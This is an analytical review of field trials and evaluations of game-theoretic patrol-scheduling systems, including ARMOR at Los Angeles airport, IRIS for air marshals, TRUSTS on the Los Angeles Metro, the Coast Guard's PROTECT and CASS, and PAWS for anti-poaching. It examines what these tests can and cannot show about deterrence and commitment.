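The trial found no statistically detectable effect from predictable visits, and a statistically significant difference between predictable and unpredictable ones. It found no significant difference between frequent and infrequent visits, so it only weakly supports the authors' suggestion that frequent inspections backfired by teaching vendors how to evade them.

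Vendors learned to evade inspections. Some hid the hake in coolers behind the stall. Others put fresh hake on ice and told inspectors it had been frozen since August, which inspectors often accepted. Both practices were rare at first, but by the end of the month nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits used one or the other. In markets far from any inspections, the shoppers found neither practice after the campaign began.

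Vendors also sold more hake in markets that the inspectors had not visited, as a model of displacement predicts. But the agency chose which markets within a circuit to inspect, partly for convenience, so this comparison is less reliable than the randomised one.

### Randomisation and commitment

The Chilean trial is the stronger evidence for randomising because its two schedules had the same number of visits. But both trials studied offenders who were new to regular enforcement, and the models published with them lead to different recommendations for the long run.

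Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak show that an agency with few inspectors may do better by concentrating on one market. Suppose a vendor gains 3 by selling hake and loses 10 if inspected, so only an inspection probability above 30% deters the sale. An agency has 40 percentage points of inspection probability to divide between two markets. If it gives each market 20%, it deters nobody, but if it gives one market all 40%, it can stop sales there. With 70 points, it can give each market 35% and stop sales in both.

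The Rajasthan researchers used their model of drivers' learning to simulate campaigns of 20 checkpoints. When simulated drivers started with the beliefs estimated for the start of the trial, the best campaign lasted 100 days and put 40% of the checkpoints on the main road. If drivers already had accurate beliefs about the campaign's usual length and locations, the best campaign lasted 20 days and put 90% there. Without the remaining 10%, drivers would know that the other roads had no checkpoints.

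Neither trial measures the gain from commitment, because both compare predictable with unpredictable enforcement and neither includes a condition that corresponds to simultaneous play. Most of the laboratory comparisons between patrols also vary the patrol while keeping the attacker's information the same.

To test the effect of commitment, an agency would need to use equally good random schedules everywhere and tell offenders the odds in only some places. It would also need to know how uninformed offenders choose, since they may not play a Nash equilibrium.

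Banerjee and colleagues considered announcing the crackdown in randomly chosen areas, but could not be sure that every driver would hear about it in time, so they simulated an announcement instead. Given drivers' estimated beliefs, the best unannounced campaign reduced drunk driving by 67%, and the best announced one by 72%. The simulated announcement told drivers only that the campaign had begun, not the odds of a checkpoint on each road, and drivers in the unannounced version still learned about the checkpoints by encountering them.

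## How can a patrol system be evaluated, and what do airports and trains show?

Drunk drivers and fish vendors break the law often enough for researchers to count the violations, but terrorist attacks are too rare to evaluate a patrol this way. If an airport would average one attack every ten years and a new patrol halves that rate, the chance of a decade without an attack rises from 37% to 61%. An attack-free decade is therefore only weak evidence that the patrol works.

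Counting arrests can mislead too. Suppose 100 people a year try to drive a weapon past a checkpoint, and the police catch 10% of them. A better schedule doubles the catch rate to 20% and scares off 60 of the 100. The police now catch 8 people instead of 10, even though the number who get through has fallen from 90 to 32. Taylor and colleagues note that measuring deterrence directly would require knowing how many attacks were never attempted because of the patrols, which is generally impossible.

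An agency could alternate between its old and new schedules and compare the results. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, who develop such systems, list the obstacles to this in *Security Applications* (2009). Agencies keep their security data secret, it may be unethical to give travellers less than the best available protection, and nobody can hold the economy, world politics or the number of planned attacks constant.

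Jain and colleagues, who built the programs for Los Angeles airport and the air marshals, add that attackers respond to the patrols they have watched, so a changing schedule may attract different attacks from a fixed one. Suppose an agency in the two-target game tests the best patrol, which covers target 1 two thirds of the time, by alternating it weekly with one that never leaves target 1. An attacker who can't tell the weeks apart sees target 1 guarded five days in six and strikes target 2. The agency then averages −4 in the weeks it uses the best patrol, although it would average −1 if it used that patrol all the time.

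Tambe (2011) argues in *Evaluating Deployed Decision-Support Systems for Security* that an agency should ask which of the available options is best, because it can often get evidence on that even when nobody can quantify the security each option provides.

### Types of test

Taylor and colleagues sort the possible tests into six types and rate examples of them for accuracy and cost:

| Type of test | Example | Accuracy | Cost |
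|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | Calculate an attacker's best response to a schedule | High | Low |
| Computer simulation | Simulate attacks on a detailed model of the site | High | Low |
| Laboratory study | Have volunteers play the attacker | Medium | Medium |
| Natural experiment | Count the attacks that the police foil | Low | Low |
| Situated study | Send a "red team" of security staff to probe the real defences | Low | High |
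| Expert review | Ask specialists to assess the whole site | Low | Medium |

"Accuracy" here mostly means precision and repeatability. Repeating a calculation gives the same answer, even if its assumptions about terrorists are wrong. A red team faces real guards and locks, but a single exercise may be unrepresentative, and the organisers have to warn some of the guards so that nobody gets hurt.

Taylor and colleagues recommend combining several types of evaluation, since each has different weaknesses. They also suggest comparing the number of suspects stopped at checkpoints with the number stopped by the airport's other security measures. If only the checkpoint number rose after a new schedule began, a general increase in crime would be a less likely explanation. They could not make this comparison because the arrest statistics were too sensitive to release.

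### What to compare with what

The meaning of a result also depends on the alternative that researchers choose. The two-target game gives a different answer for each of three comparisons:

| Comparison | Defender's averages | Difference | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed odds against a rota that alternates between the targets | −1 and −3 | 2 | Unpredictability and better odds |
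| Computed odds against an even lottery | −1 and −1.5 | 0.5 | Better odds |
| Computed odds that the attacker can see against simultaneous play | −1 and −2 | 1 | Commitment |

The attacker knows the schedules in the first two rows. With the rota, the attacker waits for a day when the patrol is at target 2, then strikes target 1. Replacing the rota with an even lottery would gain the defender 1.5 points, and weighting the lottery correctly would gain another 0.5.

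Researchers can measure what the defender gains from commitment only by comparing commitment with simultaneous play. They can compare the best commitment with a strategy for simultaneous play, or test the same patrol against attackers who can observe the odds and attackers who can't. If the best patrol is the same with and without commitment, only the second method works.

### Dogs and checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

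The Los Angeles airport police have used a program called ARMOR since August 2007 to schedule vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and bomb-sniffing dogs in its eight terminals. USC Viterbi, the engineering school where Tambe's team developed ARMOR, reported that the police used it experimentally before adopting it for normal operations. Officers enter the number of teams available, and ARMOR builds a separate game for each time slot, with payoffs from confidential formulas that reflect passenger numbers and other conditions. The program solves the games, originally with DOBSS, and draws a schedule that officers can change if needed.

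Jain and colleagues compared computed dog patrols with an even lottery, using four sets of payoffs from the airport's own models:

| Schedule | Dog teams | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Even lottery | 6 | −1.47 |
| Computed | 3 | 1.11 |
| Computed | 5 | 3.38 |
| Computed | 6 | 4.41 |

Three well-placed teams did better in the model than six placed evenly. Suppose, for example, that the defender loses 20 if an attack on one terminal succeeds and 2 if an attack on any of the other seven does, and that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Six teams assigned evenly cover each terminal 75% of the time, so the attacker strikes the most valuable terminal and the defender loses 5 on average. Three teams can cover that terminal about 93% of the time and each of the others about 30%, which reduces the average loss to about 1.4 wherever the attacker strikes.

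These figures come from a calculation that assumes the attacker knows the odds, has the payoffs that the police experts estimated, and responds optimally. The computed schedule is optimal under those assumptions, so it had to do at least as well as a uniformly random schedule with the same number of dogs. It could have done worse with half as many dogs as the random schedule, and the size of its lead suggests that the terminals differ greatly in value, at least in the experts' estimates.

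Taylor and colleagues tested how much the schedules depend on those estimates. When they multiplied the defender's losses from successful attacks by four, the checkpoint strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed only slightly with two. This fits the theory of single attacks, in which the patrol depends much more on the attacker's payoffs than on the defender's. They acknowledge, however, that game-theoretic models can be quite sensitive to errors in the payoffs.

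In separate simulations, Jain and colleagues compared ARMOR with the airport's earlier practice. Before 2007, the police rotated a single checkpoint among the inbound roads with some random changes, but they never used the same road two days running. An attacker who noticed this and saw the checkpoint on Monday knew that the same road would be clear on Tuesday. The simulated attackers watched for up to 100 days and looked for such patterns. ARMOR's schedule gave the defender a higher average payoff than either a strict rotation or a random schedule that never repeated a road on consecutive days. The simulations support avoiding patterns and weighting the roads by value, but they don't isolate the effect of commitment.

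### Weapons, arrests and expert opinion

The evidence from the airport itself is more concrete but harder to interpret. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR checkpoints turned up firearms. One vehicle contained 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle. Taylor and colleagues call the finds encouraging though inconclusive, and suggest that the checkpoints were catching potential attackers at a high rate. But calculating that rate would require an estimate of how many weapons got through, and a driver with a gun isn't necessarily planning to attack the airport.

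Jain and colleagues also compared violations found at checkpoints before and after the change. The police recorded 4 drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008. They warn against drawing strong conclusions, because the number of checkpoints had changed too. Several other things changed at about the same time:

| | Before ARMOR | With ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints in use | One on any day | Several, thanks to a larger budget |
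| Time in one place | All day | Moved during the day |
| Order of locations | Fixed sequence | Weighted lottery |

More checkpoints would probably find more drugs even if the police kept to the old sequence. By January 2009 the ARMOR checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles. A similar count for the earlier period would make it possible to compare finds per vehicle, but that comparison still would not separate the effects of randomization and of moving checkpoints during the day.

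Erroll Southers, an assistant chief of the airport police, told a congressional hearing that the airport was safer than it had been 18 months earlier, partly because of ARMOR. Israeli transport security specialists who reviewed the airport called ARMOR a key component of its defences. Such reviewers can spot obvious flaws and consider measures that the public never sees. But Southers's force had chosen the program, and a favourable review of an airport's whole security can't show how much ARMOR's scheduling contributes.

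The airport also publicised ARMOR through television, newspapers and *Newsweek*, and some experts thought this helped deter attacks. Potential attackers could learn from the coverage that the police were randomising patrols, which is part of what commitment requires. The coverage didn't include the odds, so attackers would still have had to estimate them by watching.

### Air marshals

IRIS is the related program for the US Federal Air Marshal Service, which places armed officers on a small share of American airlines' flights. Those airlines operated about 29,000 flights a day in 2009. The officers travel undercover, so they are harder for a would-be hijacker to count than dog teams. The assumption that attackers know the odds is therefore harder to defend here than at an airport, although Jain and colleagues justify the Stackelberg model partly by the risk of surveillance and insider leaks.

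*Aviation Security* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the service's planning shortly before IRIS came into use. It says that the Homeland Security Institute, a federally funded research centre, reviewed the service's approach in 2006 and found it reasonable. The institute noted, however, that marshals covered some kinds of flight less often than others, and it recommended choosing flights less predictably. In 2008 it also gave the service a study, still classified, of how well the patrols deterred attacks.

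Before it began limited use of IRIS in 2009, the service evaluated the system internally and decided that it met requirements, but didn't disclose the details. Jain and colleagues ran simulations using a week of real flights but invented payoffs. In the largest region tested, choosing uniformly at random gave the defender a payoff 19% lower than the computed schedule did. Like the comparison for the airport's dogs, this one measures how much better-chosen probabilities help under the model's assumptions.

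GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) confirms that the service was using IRIS to make its coverage of international flights less predictable. The audit examined the whole deployment strategy, and its criticisms concern decisions that officials make outside the program:

- When the service first divided its annual resources between domestic and international flights, it considered its travel budget and number of marshals but not the risk.
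- Officials chose which parts of the United States to concentrate on by consulting experts, without a formal risk assessment.
- They recorded which foreign destinations marshals would cover, but not why.

Randomizing marshals' assignments well across international flights can't correct a poor division of marshals between international and domestic flights. GAO also criticised the service's main performance measure, a score that averages results across 11 categories. The average can be high even when one important category falls short. The score also measures whether marshals fly as planned, not whether they deter anyone.

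### Fare checks on the Los Angeles Metro

Fare evasion is common and fairly harmless, so researchers can run experiments that would be impossible with terrorism. The Los Angeles Metro had about 300,000 riders a day and no barriers to stop people boarding without a ticket, so it relied on officers to check. An early scheduling program, TRUSTS, gave officers a fixed list of trains and stations to check. In four of five trials, something interrupted them, such as writing a citation, and after missing a train they often had to abandon the rest of the list.

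Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, planned for delays to train patrols with a Markov decision process, a model for choosing a series of actions when chance can affect the outcome. It produces instructions for every combination of station and time, so a delayed officer can get a new schedule from a smartphone app. In simulations of one line, riders evaded the fare whenever the expected penalty was below the $1.50 ticket price. A 5% chance of delay raised the evasion rate from 11% to 74% if delayed officers gave up and to 44% if they continued at random, but the rate barely rose if they followed the new plans.

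The researchers then tested the system on the 22-station Blue Line over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Each day, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department sent out two officers for up to two hours. On 11 days the officers followed a computed schedule, and on the other 10 they followed one that chose each move with equal probability. The researchers didn't tell them which kind they had. Officers could request a new schedule after a delay, or go somewhere that looked more promising and ask for a schedule from there.

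| | Computed schedule | Uniformly random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 11 | 10 |
| Minutes on patrol | 855 | 765 |
| Passengers checked per 30 minutes | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Captures per 30 minutes | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Warnings per 30 minutes | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| Citations per 30 minutes | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| New schedules after a delay | 18 | 16 |
| Voluntary changes by officers | 0 | 8 |

A capture is a warning, a citation or an arrest. The differences in captures, warnings, citations and passengers checked were all statistically significant.

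The computed schedules did better almost entirely because officers checked more passengers. The schedules used ridership data to send officers to busier trains and stations, where they checked 59% more passengers in the same time and caught 63% more people. This is a gain for an agency with few officers. However, officers caught about 16 people per 100 passengers checked with either schedule, so the computed schedules did not direct them to passengers who were more likely to be travelling without a ticket.

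The voluntary changes complicate the comparison because officers made them on eight of the ten days with a random schedule. The computed schedules were therefore compared with a mixture of chance and local knowledge, which Delle Fave and colleagues reasonably see as a tougher test than pure chance. But the changes may also have left less time for checking tickets, since officers on a train had to get off at the next station before they could request a new schedule.

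The statistical tests may overstate how precise the results are. The researchers divided the patrols into half-hour segments and treated each as independent, because officers checked different riders each time. But segments from the same day share officers and weather, so the trial may contain little more information than 21 separate days would. Delle Fave and colleagues also describe the order of the schedules in two ways, as a weekly switch and as pairs of days with the computed schedule always first, and neither assigns schedules to days at random.

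The researchers had no time to test a fixed deployment at the busiest stations, which might have caught just as many people in three weeks. They expected riders to learn to avoid such a deployment eventually, as drivers did with the fixed checkpoints in Rajasthan, but the trial was too short to show this.

The experiment was also too short to test commitment. The two officers checked roughly 200 passengers a day in a system with 300,000 daily riders, so hardly anyone could have learned the odds of being checked. Delle Fave and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as a test of a maximin strategy. Their model is zero-sum, so its commitment gain would be zero even if every rider knew the odds. A longer trial could measure whether people buy more tickets once they have seen the patrols. Captures would be a poor measure of success in such a trial, because effective deterrence would reduce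 them.

### An exercise against terrorism

The team also tried computed schedules for counter-terrorism patrols on the Metro. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) reports a one-day exercise in which 80 security officers, in 23 teams, protected ten stations. The officers patrolled for three hours on schedules that people had drawn up, and later for three hours on computed ones. Every half hour, observers at each station rated their agreement with 12 statements about security there on a scale from 0 to 5.

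The computed schedules scored higher on 11 of the 12 statements. The exception was whether the schedule had prevented officers from taking or completing an action, which observers found hard to judge without seeing the schedule. However, the computed schedules were always tested second, at a different time of day and after officers and observers had had three hours of practice. The ratings measured how secure the stations seemed, and nobody played an attacker, so the exercise couldn't show whether the better-rated patrols were harder to evade.

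A smaller test of patrols against ordinary crime had no comparison schedule. Two teams of two officers followed computed schedules for two hours on each of two days, covering 14 stations between them. They wrote five citations and made two arrests. The test showed that officers could follow the schedules, but not that the schedules helped them catch more people.

### Adoption as evidence

Jain and colleagues suggest that the most conclusive evidence for ARMOR and IRIS may be that security agencies adopted them and kept using them. This shows that the programs are practical. Scheduling patrols by hand is difficult because even two dog teams that can each visit any of seven terminals in each of two hours have 2,401 possible schedules, and people who try to invent random schedules tend to fall into patterns. The airport police could override ARMOR's schedules but rarely did. However, an agency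 might value the programs for the time they save, whether or not their schedules prevent more attacks.

Public information about later use is incomplete. GAO's 2016 audit shows that the air marshals were still using IRIS more than six years after its introduction. Jain and colleagues reported in 2010 that the airport police had used ARMOR for more than two years. In 2014, the Sheriff's Department was still evaluating TRUSTS. It is unclear whether any of the three programs is in use today.

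## What did the Coast Guard's port patrols show?

In April 2011 the US Coast Guard began scheduling security patrols in the port of Boston with PROTECT, a program from the team that had built ARMOR and IRIS. The Coast Guard chose the port for its fairly simple geography and mix of important targets, according to Defense Media Network's *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model*. The fullest account is *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, by An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013). Half of its ten authors worked for the Coast Guard.

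### From patrol areas to a schedule

The designers first let a boat go from any target to almost any other. This design required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, and it seemed to micromanage the crews. It also ignored that a crew can watch several targets at once. So the designers grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas. In each area, a crew can question people, observe or pass through.

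Longer activities are more likely to catch an attacker, so PROTECT can count a visit as partial coverage. If a boat visits a target on 60% of days and its activity there would stop half of all attacks, the target's coverage is 0.3.

Every patrol starts and ends at the base and must fit within a time limit. Even nine areas allow a very large number of patrols, and PROTECT shortens the list in two ways. First, it treats patrols that visit the same areas in any order, with the same activities in each, as a single "compact strategy". If a boat visits an area twice, only the more effective activity counts. Second, it discards any strategy if another protects every target at least as well and some targets better.

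An and colleagues illustrate this with three areas. Area 1 contains targets 1 and 2, area 2 contains target 3, and area 3 contains target 4. The table shows the defender's payoff from an attack on each target:

| Compact strategy | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short activity in areas 1 and 2 | 50 | 30 | 15 | −20 |
| Long activity in area 1, short in area 2 | 100 | 60 | 15 | −20 |
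| Short activity in areas 1, 2 and 3 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 10 |

PROTECT drops the first strategy because the second is at least as good everywhere. For patrols of up to 90 minutes in Boston, the compact list cut the memory needed from 540 to 20 megabytes. Without it, the program could not handle longer patrols.

PROTECT then calculates the best probability for each remaining strategy and divides it evenly among the matching routes. If a strategy has a probability of 30% and six matching routes, each route gets 5%. Finally, it draws a route and a starting hour for each day. In one sample schedule, the first day's boat leaves the base at 3 p.m., passes through areas 5, 6 and 8 to area 9, and returns the same way.

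During a 60-day test, a user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. and asked whether the program was faulty. It wasn't, because when 60 starting times are drawn at random, about two of the 24 hours go unused on average.

### Choosing a rationality parameter

PROTECT assumes that attackers follow quantal response, in which the parameter λ sets how rational they are. The three-area example shows why λ matters. If the attacker picks targets at random, the defender averages 38.75 with the second strategy and 26.25 with the third. A fully rational attacker always picks target 4, where the defender gets −20 with the second strategy and 10 with the third.

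With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 chooses almost at random, and one with λ = 4 nearly always strikes the same target. Coast Guard specialists in terrorist behaviour advised using a broad range, so the designers treated every value from 0.5 to 4 as plausible. They calculated the best patrol for various assumed values of λ, then compared the patrols' average payoffs against attackers from the whole range. The patrol designed for λ = 1.5 had the highest average.

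The zero-sum version of the two-target game, in which an unguarded hit costs the defender 4 at target 1 and 2 at target 2, shows how this works with just three values:

| Patrol designed for | Coverage of target 1 | Attacker has λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 4 | Average of the three | Fully rational attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 78% | −1.28 | −1.38 | −1.52 | −1.392 | −1.56 |
| λ = 1.5 | 70% | −1.30 | −1.31 | −1.34 | −1.320 | −1.41 |
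| λ = 4 | 68% | −1.32 | −1.32 | −1.33 | −1.323 | −1.36 |
| Full rationality | 67% | −1.33 | −1.33 | −1.33 | −1.333 | −1.33 |

Here, too, the patrol designed for a rationality value of 1.5 has a slightly better average than the others, but it does worse than the full-rationality patrol if the attacker makes no mistakes. The Boston figure is also a compromise across a range that experts considered plausible, not an estimate from observed attacks.

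### Simulated attackers

In *PROTECT*, Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) compared four patrol schedules for Boston against simulated attackers with λ between 0 and 6. The uniformly random schedule and the one designed for attackers who choose at random did well when λ was 0 but quickly got worse as λ rose. PROTECT's schedule gave the defender a higher expected payoff than the schedule designed for fully rational attackers for every λ from 0.5 to 4.

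PROTECT's lead over the full-rationality schedule grew when crews deviated from the plan. With coverage errors of up to 10 or 20 percentage points, PROTECT's schedule did better at every λ tested. The full-rationality schedule leaves several targets equally attractive, so an error is likely to weaken one of them, and the simulated attackers responded to the actual coverage. PROTECT's schedule usually has only one weakest target, so errors elsewhere matter less.

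These simulations show what an agency loses by assuming perfect rationality if attackers follow quantal response. They can't show that terrorists behave this way, and they don't include the Coast Guard's old schedules. An and colleagues also cite experiments with volunteers, in which patrols based on quantal response beat patrols that assumed full rationality for all seven sets of payoffs, and the difference was significant for five. MATCH later outperformed the patrols based on quantal response.

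The Boston game was also zero-sum. An and colleagues describe this as a simple first step, because a more general model would require separate estimates of what attackers value. In a zero-sum game, the schedule computed for a fully rational attacker is a minimax strategy, and commitment gives the defender no advantage against such an attacker. This holds even though the boats' routes do not satisfy the subset property.

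Commitment can still help the defender a little against an attacker who makes mistakes. In the two-target example with λ = 1.5, the defender averages −1.33 in simultaneous play if the attacker correctly anticipates the patrol, and −1.31 with the best commitment. The gain is about 0.02, versus a full point in the original two-target game, where the two sides value the targets differently.

### Patrols before and after

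The Coast Guard let the researchers publish graphs of how often boats visited each area on each day of the week, before and after PROTECT. The old patrols followed a clear pattern, peaking on the fifth day and dipping on the second. Crews also visited some valuable targets often on certain days and seldom on others. With PROTECT, the dip disappeared and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week.

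The researchers blurred the scale of the graphs for security reasons, so readers can see the patterns but not the number of visits. The graphs also divide the port into different areas, because the Coast Guard merged small areas into larger ones while introducing PROTECT. Merging can make visits look steadier even if the patrols don't change. Suppose a boat visits one pier three times on Monday and once on Tuesday, and the pier next to it once on Monday and three times on Tuesday. If the Coast Guard merges the two piers into one area, that area gets four visits each day.

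Merging areas can't explain why the weekly dip disappeared, because a day with few patrols has few visits however the areas are drawn. But any schedule with the same number of patrols every day would have removed the dip, even one made without game theory. The steady attention to valuable areas is closer to what PROTECT calculates, though a planner could also achieve it with a simple quota for each area.

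According to Defense Media Network, the Coast Guard judged the trial a success because the old patterns had gone, crews exceeded the required number of visits without extra boat hours, and they returned more often to the sites that the service's own risk model rated highest. GAO's *Security Risk Model Meets DHS Criteria* (2011) reviewed that risk model but not PROTECT. The Coast Guard's evidence shows that crews carried out the new schedule and that it used their time well, but not how an attacker would have responded.

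### Mock attackers and illicit activity

The Coast Guard set up a team to think like attackers with ties to al-Qaeda. The team considered these attackers' known aims, skills and resources, and assessed how well the patrols deterred them before and after PROTECT. An and colleagues report that deterrence improved, but they don't say by how much or how the team measured it.

The team also helped shape the changes it was judging. It gave boat crews new guidance on how to patrol, and its advice helped persuade the designers to adopt quantal response. Its members may have been right that the port had become harder to attack, but they weren't independent, and they could not separate the effect of the new schedule from that of their own guidance.

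Boat crews documented no illicit activity before PROTECT and some afterwards, with no increase in resources. An and colleagues see this as support for the program, but they give no numbers and don't describe the incidents. A busy port probably had some illicit activity before PROTECT, so the earlier lack of reports may partly reflect what crews looked for or wrote down. As with arrests at the Los Angeles airport, more reports could mean better detection or more crime.

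### Other explanations for the improvement

An and colleagues credit PROTECT and the new guidance jointly with better patrols. Several other things changed too:

- Planners had previously counted a place as either covered or not covered. The Coast Guard now defined several activities of different lengths and revised its tactics.
- The 60-day schedule helped the station plan crew rest, training and boat maintenance.
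- The admiral in charge of the district said that the project had invigorated the crews and become a source of pride. People often work harder when they know that others are interested in the results.
- In May 2011, a month after PROTECT came into use, US forces found plans to attack oil tankers in Osama bin Laden's house. This may have made crews more alert whatever their schedule.

No comparison port kept its old schedule, so nobody can tell how much each of these contributed. The Coast Guard introduced PROTECT in New York in early 2012 and in Los Angeles–Long Beach in February 2013. If it had given all three ports the same guidance in 2011 and recorded the same measures in each, it could have compared the ports using PROTECT with those still waiting for it.

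Even that comparison would not have measured the gain from commitment, because attackers could watch the boats both before and after the change and only the patrols differed. The Boston evidence is about whether a weighted random schedule is better than a predictable routine, and its clearest result is that the patrols stopped following the routine.

### Escorts for ferries

PROTECT assumes that targets stay where they are. In April 2013 the Coast Guard began using a second program, CASS, to schedule escorts for ferries, which an attacker can strike at any moment of the crossing. *Protecting Moving Targets with Multiple Mobile Resources* (Fang, Jiang and Tambe, 2013) describes the method. It divides the route into points and the day into short steps, then chooses the probability that an escort boat moves from each point to every other point at each step. These probabilities are much easier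 to compute than a probability for every complete route.

CASS also accounts for attacks between time steps. In one simulation with three ferries and two escorts, a schedule designed only for attacks at the steps limited the attacker's expected payoff to 3.50 at those times, but an attacker who struck just after a step could expect 4.99. Under the CASS schedule, the attacker could expect at most 3.82 at any time.

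Fang and colleagues compared CASS with a practice they had observed, in which both escorts pick the same ferry at random and stay with it. In the same simulation, a successful attack near the shore is worth 10 to the attacker, and two escorts together always stop an attack. Each ferry has no escort two thirds of the time, so the attacker can expect about 6.67. The computed schedule is clearly better, but the escorts could get much of the improvement by choosing different ferries at random. One escort stops an attack 80% of the time, so the attacker's best payoff would then be at most 4.67.

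These comparisons are all simulations. The game is again zero-sum, so the defender gains nothing from commitment. It also assumes that the attacker chooses the ferry and the time in advance and doesn't react to where the escorts are that day. Fang and colleagues argue that attack plans that depend on the escorts' positions are difficult and risky to carry out. But an attacker in a small boat may be able to see whether a ferry has an escort, and could wait for one that doesn't.

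None of the published tests of PROTECT measured how safe passengers felt, although Johnson (2013), a journalist, called it the real reason that millions of New Yorkers feel safe on the Staten Island Ferry.

### Later use and estimated benefits

The PROTECT team won the 2012 Wagner Prize, an award for operations research in practice (INFORMS, *2012 Wagner Prize Winner*). When the program reached Los Angeles–Long Beach, the Coast Guard hoped to extend it to all 361 U.S. ports (The Maritime Executive, *USC Engineered Anti-Terrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, 2013). It is unclear whether that happened. In October 2012, the Coast Guard's website described Boston as still using PROTECT. The same text was on the site in February 2017, but in an archive section, so it is not evidence of continued use.

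*Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2020) estimates the value of ten research products developed for the Coast Guard, including tools to cut the cost of harbour patrols. The median estimate of their combined net benefit is about $385 million, with a 90% chance that it lies between $54 million and $877 million. Many of the inputs were highly uncertain, and the total doesn't show how much the patrol tools contributed.

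The estimated benefit of patrols meant to prevent attacks depends mainly on the assumed reduction in risk, for which the Boston trial produced no figure. For example, if attacks cost an expected $50 million a year, a schedule that cuts the risk by 10% is worth $5 million a year, and one that cuts it by 1% is worth $500,000. *Risk-Informed Benefit–Cost Analysis for Homeland Security R&D* (Thrift and von Winterfeldt, 2021) explains how analysts at the research centre CREATE approached ferry patrols in New York Harbor. They scaled down worldwide figures for attacks on ferries to estimate the chance of an attempt, and used models and expert judgement to estimate its chance of success. The analysts weren't independent reviewers, because the government had funded PROTECT through CREATE.

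## What do the anti-poaching field tests show?

Many poachers set wire snares to trap animals, and rangers at Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda remove more than a thousand a year. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) uses records of such finds to predict where poachers will strike and to plan patrols. Milind Tambe and co-workers introduced it in 2014, and rangers have since tested parts of it in Uganda, Malaysia and Cambodia.

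### What ranger records leave out

A park's records show only where rangers found snares, so they leave out any the rangers missed. In *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring* (2018), O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues measured how often searchers miss snares in a Cambodian forest reserve. Search teams hid harmless string snares at 115 spots, some singly and some in lines, across 22 plots of one square kilometre. Two other teams then searched each plot separately, each walking about two kilometres. The organisers tried to recruit local people who had hunted with snares.

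On average, a search found only 20% of the snares. The rate ranged from 14% for single snares in mixed forest to 30% for lines of snares in evergreen forest. Neither team found anything at 80 of the 115 spots.

Signs of poaching confirm that it happened, but finding none is weak evidence that it didn't, especially if rangers crossed only a corner of the area. Rangers also visit some places every week and others never, so patrols planned from a simple map of past finds would return to where rangers already go.

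### From records to a risk map

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes the version of PAWS used in the largest field tests. PAWS divides a park into cells of one square kilometre and time into periods of two or three months. For each cell, the researchers record features such as slope, animal density and the distance to roads, rivers and villages, along with how far rangers walked there in the previous period. They use this data to train a model to predict whether rangers will find signs of poaching.

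Finds make up only 14.3% of the records at Murchison Falls, 4.7% at Queen Elizabeth National Park, also in Uganda, and 0.36% at Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. To allow for unreliable empty records, the researchers train 10 or 20 versions of the model. Each version uses all the finds but drops empty records from cells where rangers walked less than a minimum distance, which differs between versions. PAWS then combines the versions' predictions, using the weights that best fit the data.

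The researchers trained the model on three years of records and tested it on the fourth. They scored it by how often it ranked a random cell with a find above a random cell without one. Guessing would score 50%. The best version averaged about 70% at Murchison Falls, 72% at Queen Elizabeth and 78% at Srepok. Because the test data were also ranger records, these scores measure how well PAWS predicts finds rather than poaching itself.

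### Routes as flows

To plan routes, PAWS makes a copy of the map for each time step and links each cell to itself and its neighbours in the next copy. A patrol is then a path through the copies that starts and ends at a ranger post.

Suppose a patrol has time to walk from its post to one neighbouring cell, A or B, and back. If the planner sends 0.6 of a unit of "flow" through A and 0.4 through B, then over ten patrols A gets six visits and B gets four. The flow also describes a mixed strategy, in which each patrol goes to A with probability 0.6. As with the Coast Guard's ferry escorts, using flows means the planner doesn't have to list every possible route.

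Let c<sub>v</sub> be the total patrol effort in cell *v*, and g<sub>v</sub>(c<sub>v</sub>) the predicted chance that rangers find poaching there with that effort. PAWS chooses the flow that maximizes

Σ<sub>v</sub> g<sub>v</sub>(c<sub>v</sub>).

The 2019 version also penalizes uncertain predictions. It replaces g<sub>v</sub> with g<sub>v</sub>(1 − βν<sub>v</sub>), where ν<sub>v</sub> measures the model's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1 and β sets how cautious the plan is. With β = 1, a cell with predicted chance 0.30 and uncertainty 0.8 scores 0.06, while a cell with predicted chance 0.25 and uncertainty 0.1 scores 0.225, so the second cell takes priority.

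Xu and colleagues report that this change increases snare detection by 30% on average, but they calculated that figure without sending out any patrols. They scored the cautious plan and the ordinary plan with the formula that penalizes uncertainty. The cautious plan maximizes that formula, so it could not have scored lower.

### Finding snares or preventing them

PAWS looks for patrols that find as many snares as possible. The case for commitment is that visible patrols can influence where poachers set snares, or whether they set them at all. These aims can conflict, as in this invented example of a single cell:

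| Distance rangers walk | Chance that poachers set snares | Chance that rangers find them if set | Chance of a find | Chance that snares stay in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 80% | 30% | 24% | 56% |
| 6 km | 20% | 70% | 14% | 6% |

The longer patrol protects far more animals, but mostly by discouraging poachers, which leaves less to find. A planner who counts finds would therefore choose the shorter patrol, even if the four kilometres saved had no better use.

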